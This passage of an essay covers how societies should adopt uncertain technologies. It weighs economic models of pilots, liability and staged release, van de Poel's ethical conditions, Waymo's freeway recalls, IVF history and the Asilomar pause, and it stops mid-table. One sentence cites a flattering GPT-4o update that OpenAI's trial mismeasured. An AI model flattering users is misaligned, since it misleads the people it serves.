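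Suppose first that adoption is reversible. If *p* is the probability that AI is harmful, the expected value of full use from the start is:

*b* − *pd* + δ(1 − *p*)*b*

The first two terms are the first period's benefit minus its expected harm. The last is the second period's benefit, discounted by δ, which the planner collects only if AI turns out to be safe. The total can be positive even when the planner expects a loss in the first period. For example, if *b* is 10, *d* is 60, *p* is 0.25 and there is no discounting, the planner loses 5 on average in the first period and gains 7.5 in the second. Refusing to start avoids the expected loss of 5, but the planner then never learns enough to collect the 7.5. Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, describes this as reversing the precautionary argument.

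If adoption is irreversible, early users have to keep using AI even after the planner discovers that it is harmful. Gans finds that, in that case, a planner who would adopt AI on present evidence should be more cautious than if no new information were expected. A planner who would reject AI on present evidence may do better to allow some use to find out whether the rejection is a mistake, as long as the risk is not too high.

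Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can discover the harm without using the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". When he puts lab learning into his own model, the reason to hurry disappears, and irreversibility again favours delay. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can learn enough about a technology without using it.

Gans thinks that lab learning suits medicines, building materials and other products that behave much the same in a test as outside it, but works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI may demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn. A laboratory would probably capture only the direct effect. Similarly, study was enough to reveal the privacy problem with the Dutch smart meters, but not the effects of European biofuels.

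### A two-period illustration

An invented example shows how reversibility and the source of information interact. Full use of a technology brings a benefit of 10 per period for two periods, with no discounting. It also has a 25% chance of causing harm of 30 per period. A pilot covers 10% of users, and any amount of use reveals after one period whether the technology is harmful.

Full release is worth 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 2.5 on average in the first period. If the release is reversible, the planner withdraws a harmful technology and keeps a safe one, so the second period is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and the total is 10. If the release is irreversible, the second period is worth another 2.5 and the total is 5.

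The pilot yields 0.25 in the first period and 7.5 in the second, for a total of 7.75. If the pilot's users cannot stop, the total falls by 0.5 to 7.25. Waiting yields nothing in the first period. In the second, it yields 7.5 if study alone reveals the harm, and 2.5 if the planner has to release the technology without knowing.

| Release can be undone? | Study alone reveals harm? | Full release | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
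|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 7.75 | 7.5 | Full release |
| Yes | No | 10 | 7.75 | 2.5 | Full release |
| No | Yes | 5 | 7.25 | 7.5 | Wait |
| No | No | 5 | 7.25 | 2.5 | Pilot |

In the third row, waiting beats the pilot by only 0.25. A planner who is unsure whether study will reveal the harm should wait only if the chance that it will is above 95%, because waiting turns out much worse than the pilot if the study fails.

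If the possible harm is 100 instead of 30, full release loses 15 on average in each period when the truth is unknown. A planner who waits and learns nothing should then never release the technology, so waiting is worth zero in that case.

| Release can be undone? | Study alone reveals harm? | Full release | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −7.5 | 6 | 7.5 | Wait |
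| Yes | No | −7.5 | 6 | 0 | Pilot |
| No | Yes | −30 | 3.75 | 7.5 | Wait |
| No | No | −30 | 3.75 | 0 | Pilot |

Full release now loses in every row, even though the planner can withdraw the technology in two of them. Being able to stop later does not compensate for the damage done in the first period. Reversibility is therefore a good argument for general release only when the harm before withdrawal would be fairly small.

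### How much a small pilot reveals

The pilot does well in these tables because any amount of use is assumed to reveal whether the technology is harmful. Under Gans's assumption, a pilot with 10% of users would have only a 10% chance of exposing a harmful technology. With a possible harm of 30, the pilot's value falls from 7.75 to 3.25 if it is reversible, and from 7.25 to 3.2 if it is not. Full release is then worth more in both cases. If release is irreversible and study reveals nothing, the best choice is to start with 75% of users, which is worth about 5.3.

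With a possible harm of 100, the pilot becomes worthless under this assumption, because general release would still be too risky even if the pilot revealed no harm. The planner would have to expose at least two-thirds of all users before the absence of observed harm could justify release, and the expected damage from that exposure would exceed any later gain. If study cannot reveal the harm either, the best choice is never to use the technology.

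Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use a more flexible formula. If *m* people take part in a test, the chance that it produces useful information is:

(*m*/κ)^α

Here κ is the number of participants that would make success certain, and α controls how much the first participants contribute. If κ is one million and 10,000 people take part, the chance of success is 1% when α is 1, 10% when α is 0.5, and 63% when α is 0.1. Gans's assumption is the case where α is 1 and κ is the whole population. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) assumed that any test succeeds, so the smallest possible test was best.

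In the 2026 version, α is below 1, so the first few participants are especially informative. Some testing is therefore always worthwhile when the expected harm is too high for immediate release, though this result ignores the fixed cost of running a test. The best test size increases with the value of a better decision later and decreases with the harm expected from each additional participant. If α were above 1, small tests would reveal almost nothing, and the choice would be between a very large test and none.

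None of these papers estimates α from data. A low value seems reasonable for injuries to individual users, and a high one for effects on markets or elections that appear only at scale. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style commentary, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That advice works only if small trials are informative. In his formal model with reversible adoption, however, the best choice is always full use or none.

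### Developers who do not bear the full harm

These calculations assume a planner who cares about everyone. A company that decides for itself will usually count only the harm it suffers. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that companies therefore adopt too early, and sometimes in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

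Guerreiro and colleagues study the same problem with a single developer. Suppose a program is worth €100 to each user, but each user's activity costs every one of a million people a tenth of a cent. Each user therefore costs society €1,000, for a net loss of €900. A developer who bears only one person's share of that cost will still release the program, because each €100 sale costs the developer only a tenth of a cent.

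The standard economic remedy is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works in their model if developers pay in full and agree with society about the risk. They then relax both conditions. The two-period illustration with a possible harm of 100 shows the effect, assuming the developer collects the whole benefit of 10 as revenue.

A fully liable developer that accepts the 25% risk expects to lose 15 in the first period of a full release, so it will prefer a pilot. If the law limits payments to the developer's revenue, it can lose only the 10 it has just earned. It then expects to make 7.5 in each period, or 15 in total, from a release that leaves society 7.5 worse off on average, even if the release can be undone. A fully liable developer that believes the risk is 5% will also choose full release, because it expects to earn 10 and pay only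 5.

Liability also fails when nobody can measure the harm or trace it to a particular developer. Charging developers in advance for the expected harm avoids some of these problems, but the correct charge is higher for more optimistic developers, which would give them a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator decide in two stages. The regulator first allows general release or limits the technology to a test with a set number of users, then approves or withdraws it based on the results. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as evidence that companies sometimes run such tests voluntarily, although in their economic model developers test less cautiously than society would want.

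This policy achieves the best outcome in their model, but they define "best" by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator greatly overestimates a danger, the policy will keep a useful technology from the public. The regulator must also measure the right thing, which OpenAI failed to do in its trial of the flattering GPT-4o update.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans models a choice between two competing technologies and finds that liability after the fact outperforms prior restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to developers' private beliefs, which his model leaves out. Liability seems most suitable where courts can measure the harm, the developer can afford to pay, and both sides roughly agree on the risk. Often, none of these conditions holds for the worst harms a new technology could cause.

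The option to test first can also make society more willing to try risky technology. In a numerical example from the 2023 paper, a planner who must release a program to everyone chooses an innovation level of 0.16, on a scale where higher levels are more useful but riskier. A planner who can test first chooses 10.7, because a small trial limits the damage if the program turns out badly. An unregulated developer chooses 0.6. Required testing may therefore encourage riskier but more useful technology, although in the earlier paper, developers who expect to be tested may take more risk than society would like.

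### What the models leave out

To use any of the three models, someone must name the possible harm and estimate its probability. The models can therefore help a planner investigate a suspected danger, but they give no guidance when no one can do this.

The models of Gans and of Acemoglu and Lensman also treat the absence of observed harm as evidence of safety. This is reasonable only if harm would appear within the period of observation. Suppose that in the illustration with a possible harm of 100, the harm stays hidden throughout the first period, as the diseases caused by asbestos did for years, so a pilot reveals nothing about it. A planner who mistakes the lack of observed harm for proof of safety will go on to full release and lose 16.5 on average, whereas one who recognises that the pilot was uninformative will stop and lose at most 3. Guerreiro and colleagues address part of this problem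 by letting short-run effects differ from long-run ones. In their model, a developer may withdraw a product that has done little visible harm, because too much uncertainty remains.

A further difficulty is that all three models subtract harm from benefit, so both must be in the same units. Acemoglu and Lensman include damage to democracy among their examples and express it as lost output, but fair elections and the freedom to walk through a city unrecorded have no market price. An assessor can still use the models without an exact price by working backward from the level of harm at which the decision would change. In the original illustration, when release is reversible and study reveals nothing, full release is better than the pilot if the harm is below 40, or four times the benefit, and worse above that. An assessor who cannot put a price on a loss of privacy may still be able to judge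 whether it is worse than four times the benefit.

Rights are harder to include, because many people think a right should not be overridden just because others would gain enough. If a program denied some defendants a fair hearing, a large enough benefit to the courts would justify it in any of these models. A planner could first rule out the options that violate rights and then compare the rest. The models can be used this way, but they do not determine which options to rule out.

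These models also give little information about who bears the losses. Acemoglu and Lensman use a single representative household, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the government can use payments to produce any distribution it wants. Unless such payments are actually made, some people may end up worse off even when the total gain is positive. When the harm is 100 and release is reversible, the pilot is worth 6 overall, but its participants lose 1.5 on average during the trial. Everyone together gains 7.5 afterward, and 90% of that gain goes to people who took no risk.

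Countries may face a similar imbalance. Gans points out that each government has a reason to let others try a technology first, because it can learn from what happens elsewhere. Nobody learns from use if every government waits, but if one goes ahead, its citizens bear the early harm while other countries learn from the results without sharing that harm.

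## When an experiment on society is ethically acceptable

Early users of a new technology are in much the same position as subjects in a medical trial, because their injuries teach everyone else what to avoid. Doctors have had written codes for the treatment of trial subjects since the late 1940s, but no equivalent covers most consumer technology. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, compares the iPhone, which Apple announced in 2007, with a revolutionary cancer drug. Society would have insisted on a decade of trials before the drug went on sale, but Apple sold the phone without such trials, even though nobody could predict how near-universal use would affect privacy or attention.

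### An experiment by any name

Van de Poel argues that introducing a poorly understood technology into society is an experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. Some of its consequences will probably surprise the developers, even if they make every reasonable effort to anticipate them, and people will discover these only by living with the technology and its risks.

Scientists usually mean more by an experiment than the release of a new technology. *Editors' Overview* (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey, 2016) introduces a collection of papers on treating such releases as experiments, two of which raise this problem. Hansson distinguishes scientific experiments from non-experimental observations. Kroes argues that control, which scientists expect of an experiment, loses its usual meaning when the thing under study is a whole system of machines, people and institutions. By the scientific standard,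 a company that releases a product and records nothing has not run an experiment. That hardly excuses the company, because its customers face the same risks as experimental subjects and nobody gains the knowledge that might have justified exposing them. Van de Poel wants people to turn such accidental experiments into deliberate ones that are designed for learning and meet ethical conditions.

### Why individual consent fits badly

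In medicine, the best-known condition for an ethically acceptable experiment is informed consent, which means that researchers explain the risks and each subject agrees or declines. Martin and Schinzinger's textbook *Ethics in Engineering* proposed the same rule for technology in 1983, but van de Poel thinks it fits badly.

A city that admits driverless taxis cannot list everyone who will cross the road in front of one. It also cannot tell them everything they would need to know to give informed consent, because some of the possible harms are unknown. Researchers running a clinical trial have a list of participants and usually know at least which effects are possible.

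Requiring individual consent would also give everyone a veto, however large the benefits to others. Suppose a city has 800,000 residents, and only one person in 100,000 would refuse the taxis. On average eight residents would refuse, and the chance that nobody would is about one in 3,000. This problem doesn't arise in medicine, because a patient who declines a drug does not stop others from taking it. The same is true of sunscreen that contains nanoparticles. But people who live near a nuclear power station can't decline the risk of a meltdown unless the station closes for everyone.

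Martin and Schinzinger tried to fix the consent rule by letting a representative group consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure. Van de Poel replies that they left it unclear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, any one member can still block the experiment. If a majority is enough, the people who voted against have not consented, and the procedure is a form of collective decision-making.

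The textbook chapter keeps consent as an ideal that developers should aim for but will never fully reach. This works well for informing people, since telling most people about a risk is better than telling nobody. It works less well for getting their agreement, because the few who object still bear the risk.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel therefore went back to the broader principles behind consent. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had named four: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. He sorted the articles of three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule) under these principles and found that the principles covered nearly every obligation. He then rewrote the obligations as sixteen conditions for technology, where the risks are less well known and often collective.

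Seven of van de Poel's conditions concern avoiding harm. Nobody can promise that an experiment with unknown risks will do no harm, so he asks for reasonable prevention and a quick response to any harm that occurs. Developers should first use every other reasonable way of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests. They should monitor the experiment while protecting privacy, be able and willing to change or stop it, and contain the risks as far as they reasonably can. They should scale up gradually, keep the design flexible enough to avoid lock-in, and avoid undermining society's resilience. The last three conditions come from the tradition of trial and error that includes Popper, Collingridge and Wildavsky.

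Two conditions concern doing good. The first is that there must be reason to expect some social benefit. Van de Poel requires this because an experimental technology always might harm somebody in an unknown way, which is his answer to people who would say that a company may sell whatever it likes as long as it harms nobody. He does not require the benefits to outweigh the risks, because people do not yet know enough to calculate that. The second condition is a clear division of responsibility. A clinical trial has an investigator in charge, but engineers, companies and governments may all share in a social experiment, and perhaps nobody will learn from it unless someone has that job.

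Four conditions protect autonomy in place of individual consent. The subjects should be informed, a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and the subjects should be able to influence it and withdraw from it. Information and approval alone would not be enough, since a majority might approve an experiment that sacrifices a few people for everyone else.

Three of the conditions concern justice. Vulnerable people should be kept out of the experiment, receive extra protection, or particularly benefit from it. Hazards and benefits should be fairly distributed. Harm should be reversible or, where that is impossible, victims should be compensated.

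Formally meeting a condition may not make an experiment acceptable. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to technologies such as warehouse robots and tracking wristbands. Employees may be formally free to refuse a wristband that reports their sleep and health to their employer, but feel they have to wear it to avoid standing out. A right to withdraw protects them only if they can use it without penalty.

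Van de Poel calls the conditions prima facie obligations, meaning that people must follow them unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and he does not want them used as a checklist. This makes the framework adaptable, but it does not rank the conditions, so two assessors could agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about whether to allow it. Jan Bergen, one of his critics, would make part of the framework absolute. As Doorn and colleagues report, Bergen holds that an experiment is responsible only if people can stop it and undo its consequences. That is a sensible demand for nuclear waste, which is his example, but taken strictly it would forbid any experiment that might kill even one person, including most trials of new medicines, because nobody can undo a death.

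### Driverless taxis

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to 15 American cities. Its published crash data covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 93% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about three of these most serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58.

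Waymo has an interest in these figures, but it bases them on crash reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison, using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind typically reported to the police. The benefit on city streets is therefore well supported. But Waymo's data does not cover freeways or include a separate result for deaths, because its cars have driven too few miles for either comparison.

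Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. According to Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, by June 2026 it was recalling nearly 4,000 taxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The problem came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another taxi then drove onto the shoulder to get around police who were slowing traffic.

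On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first was about how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, and it still had no permanent fix at the end of the month. The second was about how they respond to police directing traffic by hand, and it followed a collision. Waymo had finished updating the software for the second recall before filing it.

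Van de Poel's conditions give a mixed verdict on this experiment:

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use other ways of learning first | Mostly met | Closed-course trials and supervised road tests came first |
| Monitor risks, protect privacy | Disputed | Waymo publishes its mileage, but its cars' sensors also record passers-by |
| Be able and willing to adapt or stop | Disputed | Waymo can change its software quickly, but some fixes failed |
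| Contain risks | Disputed | Few injuries on city streets, repeated errors on freeways |
| Scale up gradually | Met | Waymo added cities and freeways over several years |
| Stay flexible, avoid lock-in | Met so far | The company owns the cars and can withdraw them |
| Preserve resilience | Disputed | Some cars stopped at intersections during a power cut |
| Expect social benefits | Met on city streets | Far fewer injuries than with human drivers |
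| Divide responsibility clearly | Partly met | California police can now cite the company for traffic violations |
| Inform subjects | Partly met | Passengers choose the service, but other road users may know little about it |
| Get democratic approval | Disputed | State agencies issue the permits |
| Let subjects influence the experiment | Partly met | The public could comment on California's new rules |
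| Let subjects withdraw | Unmet | Other road users cannot opt out |
| Protect vulnerable people | Disputed | Fewer injured pedestrians, but cars have passed stopped school buses |
| Distribute hazards and benefits fairly | Disputed | Road workers face a hazard so that passengers can travel faster |
| Reverse or compensate harm | Partly met | Injured people can claim compensation, but deaths are irreversible |

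The freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a regulator who counted only crashes would have seen nothing wrong. Whether a car entering a closed lane kills someone depends largely on whether a worker is there. Monitoring therefore has to cover dangerous behaviour as well as its results.

Willingness to adapt also does little good if the adaptations do not work. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into whether a software update fixed the taxis' failure to wait behind stopped school buses. Most of the violations took place after Waymo had announced the update. Federal investigators are separately examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school.

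Official approval doesn't guarantee that a service is ready. In August 2023, a state commission allowed Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, according to a California State Assembly document. California has since tightened its rules. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says companies must now answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

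Waymo's taxis most clearly fail the condition that people can withdraw from the experiment. A passenger who distrusts Waymo can order another taxi, but a cyclist or a road worker can avoid its cars only by staying off the roads. A defender can reply that nobody can withdraw from sharing the road with drunk drivers, and that Waymo's cars replace a larger risk of the same kind. This reply is fairly strong for city streets today, but it was weaker in 2020, before the crash data existed, and it does not yet justify the freeway service. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation study that found that releasing slightly safer cars early would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a good reason not to demand perfection, though the people saved may not be those the early cars injure.

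### Ramsey's case against the first attempt

Van de Poel's framework assumes that most experiments can become acceptable if people run them carefully enough. The American theologian Paul Ramsey argued that some should never begin. His example was in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. In *Shall We "Reproduce"?*, which the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published in 1972, Ramsey concluded that IVF was morally prohibited without exception.

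He reasoned that doctors could not know whether IVF was safe for children until some children had been born through it. Animal tests might reduce the doubt but could not remove it. The first children would therefore bear a risk of serious damage that they could not consent to and that their parents could not properly accept for them. Parents may agree to an experimental treatment for a sick child because the child needs it, but a child who has not been conceived has no illness to treat and loses nothing by never existing. The benefit would go to the parents and to medicine. If it is wrong to impose such a risk on one person for the sake of others, the first attempt is wrong, and doctors can never ethically find out whether later attempts would be safe.

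Better monitoring or gradual scaling would not answer Ramsey's argument, because in his view even one birth is too many. He did not need to show that the risk was high, only that doctors could not rule out serious damage, which was true in 1972.

### What happened to in vitro fertilisation

In 1971 the British Medical Research Council refused to fund research on human conception by the physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe. Martin Johnson and colleagues studied the council's archives for *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support for research on human conception in 1971* (2010) and found that its advisers feared abnormal babies and wanted experiments on other primates first. The advisers also considered the work an experiment rather than a treatment, so they applied a higher standard of safety. Some of their reasons had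 little to do with the child. They thought infertility less urgent than population growth, doubted the clinical arrangements in Cambridge, and disliked the publicity the two men attracted.

The refusal was less absolute than Ramsey's, since good results in primates might have changed the advisers' minds. Edwards and Steptoe continued with private money. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born healthy in July 1978. The council began to support the research after just two healthy babies had been born.

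More than ten million children have since been born through IVF and related methods, and most are healthy. However, in *Reproductive Technologies and the Risk of Birth Defects* (2012), Michael Davies and colleagues compared about 6,000 births after assisted conception in South Australia with about 300,000 others and found birth defects in 8.3% of the assisted group and 5.8% of the rest. Part of the gap came from differences between the parents, such as the mother's age. After adjustment for these differences, the odds of a defect were 28% higher for assisted conception as a whole, but only 7% higher for standard IVF, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were 57% higher when doctors had injected a single sperm into the egg, a technique introduced in the early 1990s. The risk was also higher for women with a history of infertility who conceived without help, so the treatment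 may not explain all of the increase.

Doctors also did harm by transferring several embryos at once, which led to many twins and premature births. They have since moved towards transferring one. Effects in old age remain unknown, because Louise Brown, the first person born through IVF, is only 48.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Every child faces risks before it can consent. In the Australian study, nearly 6% of the children conceived without assistance had a birth defect. If it were always wrong to expose a future child to a risk of serious damage without its consent, it would be wrong to have children at all. Ramsey could answer that the risks of ordinary conception are familiar, whereas IVF might add unknown ones. But then his objection is to the size or novelty of the risk, and lack of consent is not enough to make IVF wrong. The first women to become pregnant while taking a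 new epilepsy medicine also exposed their children to an unknown risk, and few people would say that all of them acted wrongly.

Another reply draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Louise Brown would not have existed without IVF, so it is hard to say that IVF would have made her worse off, even if it had damaged her health, unless her life had been so bad that it was not worth living. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that the first children would have been victims. But the same reasoning would wrongly excuse a clinic that knowingly created severely ill children whenever it could not have created healthier ones instead.

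A more plausible standard, between the two, is that doctors may make a first attempt if they have good evidence that the risk to the child is not much greater than in ordinary conception, and if they will follow the child's health and stop making attempts if problems appear. By this standard, the dispute of 1971 was about whether results in mice and rabbits were enough evidence without tests in primates, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

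Ramsey's argument still holds where that evidence is missing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. There were simpler ways to protect them from their father's infection, and the scientist could not rule out damage elsewhere in their genes. His experiment imposed a new risk on children who did not need it, which is just what Ramsey condemned.

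### Can a good outcome justify the first attempt?

We have to judge a decision by what the person could have known at the time, so the success of IVF in 1978 does not by itself show that Edwards and Steptoe were right to try it. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone still acted wrongly. Two healthy babies were very little evidence that IVF was safe. If it had damaged one child in five, there would have been a 64% chance that the first two were healthy. To be 95% confident that the rate of damage was below 5%, doctors would have needed 59 healthy births in a row.

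The millions of IVF births show that the danger was much smaller than critics feared, and that a permanent ban would have prevented a great deal of good. This counts more against Ramsey's rule than in favour of the first attempt, because the rule forbids the attempts that could show it to be mistaken. But IVF is a favourable example. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women without adequate tests of its effects on the foetus. It damaged about 10,000 children before its maker withdrew it there in 1961. Nobody had set up a trial that would have revealed the harm after the first few cases.

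### Objections to measuring

People may nevertheless be more comfortable with a release of that kind than with a trial. Michelle Meyer and colleagues tested this in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). In one of their scenarios, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of the safety steps that prevent infections when they insert a catheter. Some participants read that the director would print the steps on every doctor's badge, and others that the director would hang a poster of them in every procedure room. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to one method or the other, then adopt whichever led to fewer infections.

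Participants found the badge and the poster acceptable but often objected to an experiment comparing them. The same pattern appeared in 16 studies with 5,873 people, covering nine subjects that included poverty reduction and the design of driverless cars. It was just as strong among people who knew more about science. Some participants seemed to think that an experiment required consent but a policy for everyone did not. Others apparently assumed that experts should already know what works. Neither explanation accounted for the whole effect.

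Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied in *The minimum mean paradox* (2019) that the averages might be misleading. Suppose that Ann gives the badge 5 out of 5 and the poster 3, while Ben does the reverse, so both policies average 4. If each of them rates an experiment comparing the two only as highly as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 3. It then looks less popular than either policy, although Ann and Ben have nothing against experiments and only dislike the chance of getting the worse option.

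To test this, Patrick Heck and colleagues, including Meyer, asked the same people to rate both policies and the comparison. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (2020) reported that a substantial number rated the comparison below even the policy they liked less, which the arithmetic cannot explain. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023), by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbaek and Panagiotis Mitkidis, reached the conclusion given in its title. The evidence now suggests that some people object to some comparisons in themselves, but not that the public dislikes experiments in general. All of these studies asked about imaginary cases, where objecting had no consequences.

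Even if the public objects to comparing two options, the objection is hard to defend when both are acceptable and nobody knows which is better. When a hospital compares two reminder systems, each patient gets one that the director could have imposed on everyone. The patients face no additional risk from the treatment, and the hospital learns something. People can still have good reasons to object to a particular trial, for example if it collects private data or if the researchers already suspect that one option is worse.

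Deploying a technology without measuring its effects therefore deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It exposes people to the same unknown harms as an experiment but fails van de Poel's condition of monitoring, so nobody can tell when to stop. Rules can discourage measurement. If a hospital needs an ethics committee's approval to compare two systems but not to install one of them on every ward, it has a reason not to compare them. Driverless taxi companies face a similar incentive. They must report their crashes to federal regulators but not their mileage, so a company can avoid having its crash rate compared with its rivals' by keeping its mileage secret. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage.

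## Pauses, staged trials and stopping rules

Measuring a technology's effects does little good unless somebody can stop the work when the results are bad. Under most rules for doing this, people divide a project into stages, name the questions to answer in each stage, and begin the next stage only if the answers are good enough. The decision point between two stages is called a stage gate. A stopping rule applies within a stage and specifies in advance which result will suspend or end the trial.

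A hospital could test its patient-ranking software in stages. It would first run the software on old records, and start a pilot only if the software ranks patients who speak little English as accurately as everyone else. It would end the pilot after a set number of dangerous rankings. Such rules can fail if their conditions are so vague that any result meets them, or if the person enforcing them has no power over the people who want to proceed.

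### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg was doing early work of this kind with material that included genes from a virus that causes tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that the material might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut as well as in laboratories. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the work. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the genes worked. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to deal with the matter, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

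The result was Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter to the journal *Science*. Its eleven signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria resistance or toxin genes they did not already carry, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause.

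In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. The scientists still found the hazards extremely hard to estimate, but during the meeting they realised that they could make the experiments far safer by breeding bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Most of them therefore agreed to resume work on condition that the containment matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

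| Estimated risk | What the experiment might produce | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | A new kind of organism that is unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
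| Moderate | An organism that could well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
| High | An organism that could do severe damage | Air locks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria that cannot spread |

Some experiments stayed on hold because no existing laboratory could contain them. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make harmful products.

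The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these proposals into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines' middle grade of biological containment was supposed to let only about one bacterium in 100 million survive outside the laboratory. The number of survivors would therefore depend on how much culture escaped. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so about ten bacteria would survive if one millilitre escaped, and about 100,000 if ten litres did.

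Berg and colleagues had called for protection to be strictest at the start and for scientists to reassess the risks every year. The NIH guidelines accordingly included a procedure for amending them. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules. Relaxing them was an achievement, because precautions often stay in place after the reasons for them are gone.

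The rule could stop most of the work because the NIH paid for the vast majority of American research on recombinant DNA and could withhold its money. The rule did not have the force of law, and legislators passed none of the various controls they proposed in the 1970s. A company using its own funds did not face the same pressure.

Asilomar shows that scientists can agree on a pause, keep to it and end it on stated terms. People sometimes cite it as a case of scientists who saw a danger early and averted it, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a historical study meant to check that account. The events do not show that the pause prevented an accident, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than those who called for the pause had feared.

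Critics often say that Asilomar left out the wider ethical questions, and the summary statement supports this. It deals with the escape of dangerous organisms but doesn't mention altering human genes, making weapons or owning the results. The narrow agenda probably helped 150 people reach agreement in four days. It also meant that researchers went ahead with their work after answering only the questions about safety.

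### The SPICE balloon

The people who set the gate for a British climate experiment tried to avoid that omission. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Most of the work took place at desks and in laboratories, but the team planned an outdoor trial for 2012, in which a balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose while they pumped water through it. They wanted to see how the balloon and hose would move in the wind so that they could model a system twenty times as tall. The trial would have released about 150 litres of water, which Matthew Watson, the project's leader, compared to two baths.

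The project's main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), made the trial conditional on passing a stage gate. It appointed a panel of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and a member of a civil society group. Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the panel, lists the five criteria in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (Macnaghten, 2023).

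| Criterion | Panel's finding |
|---|---|
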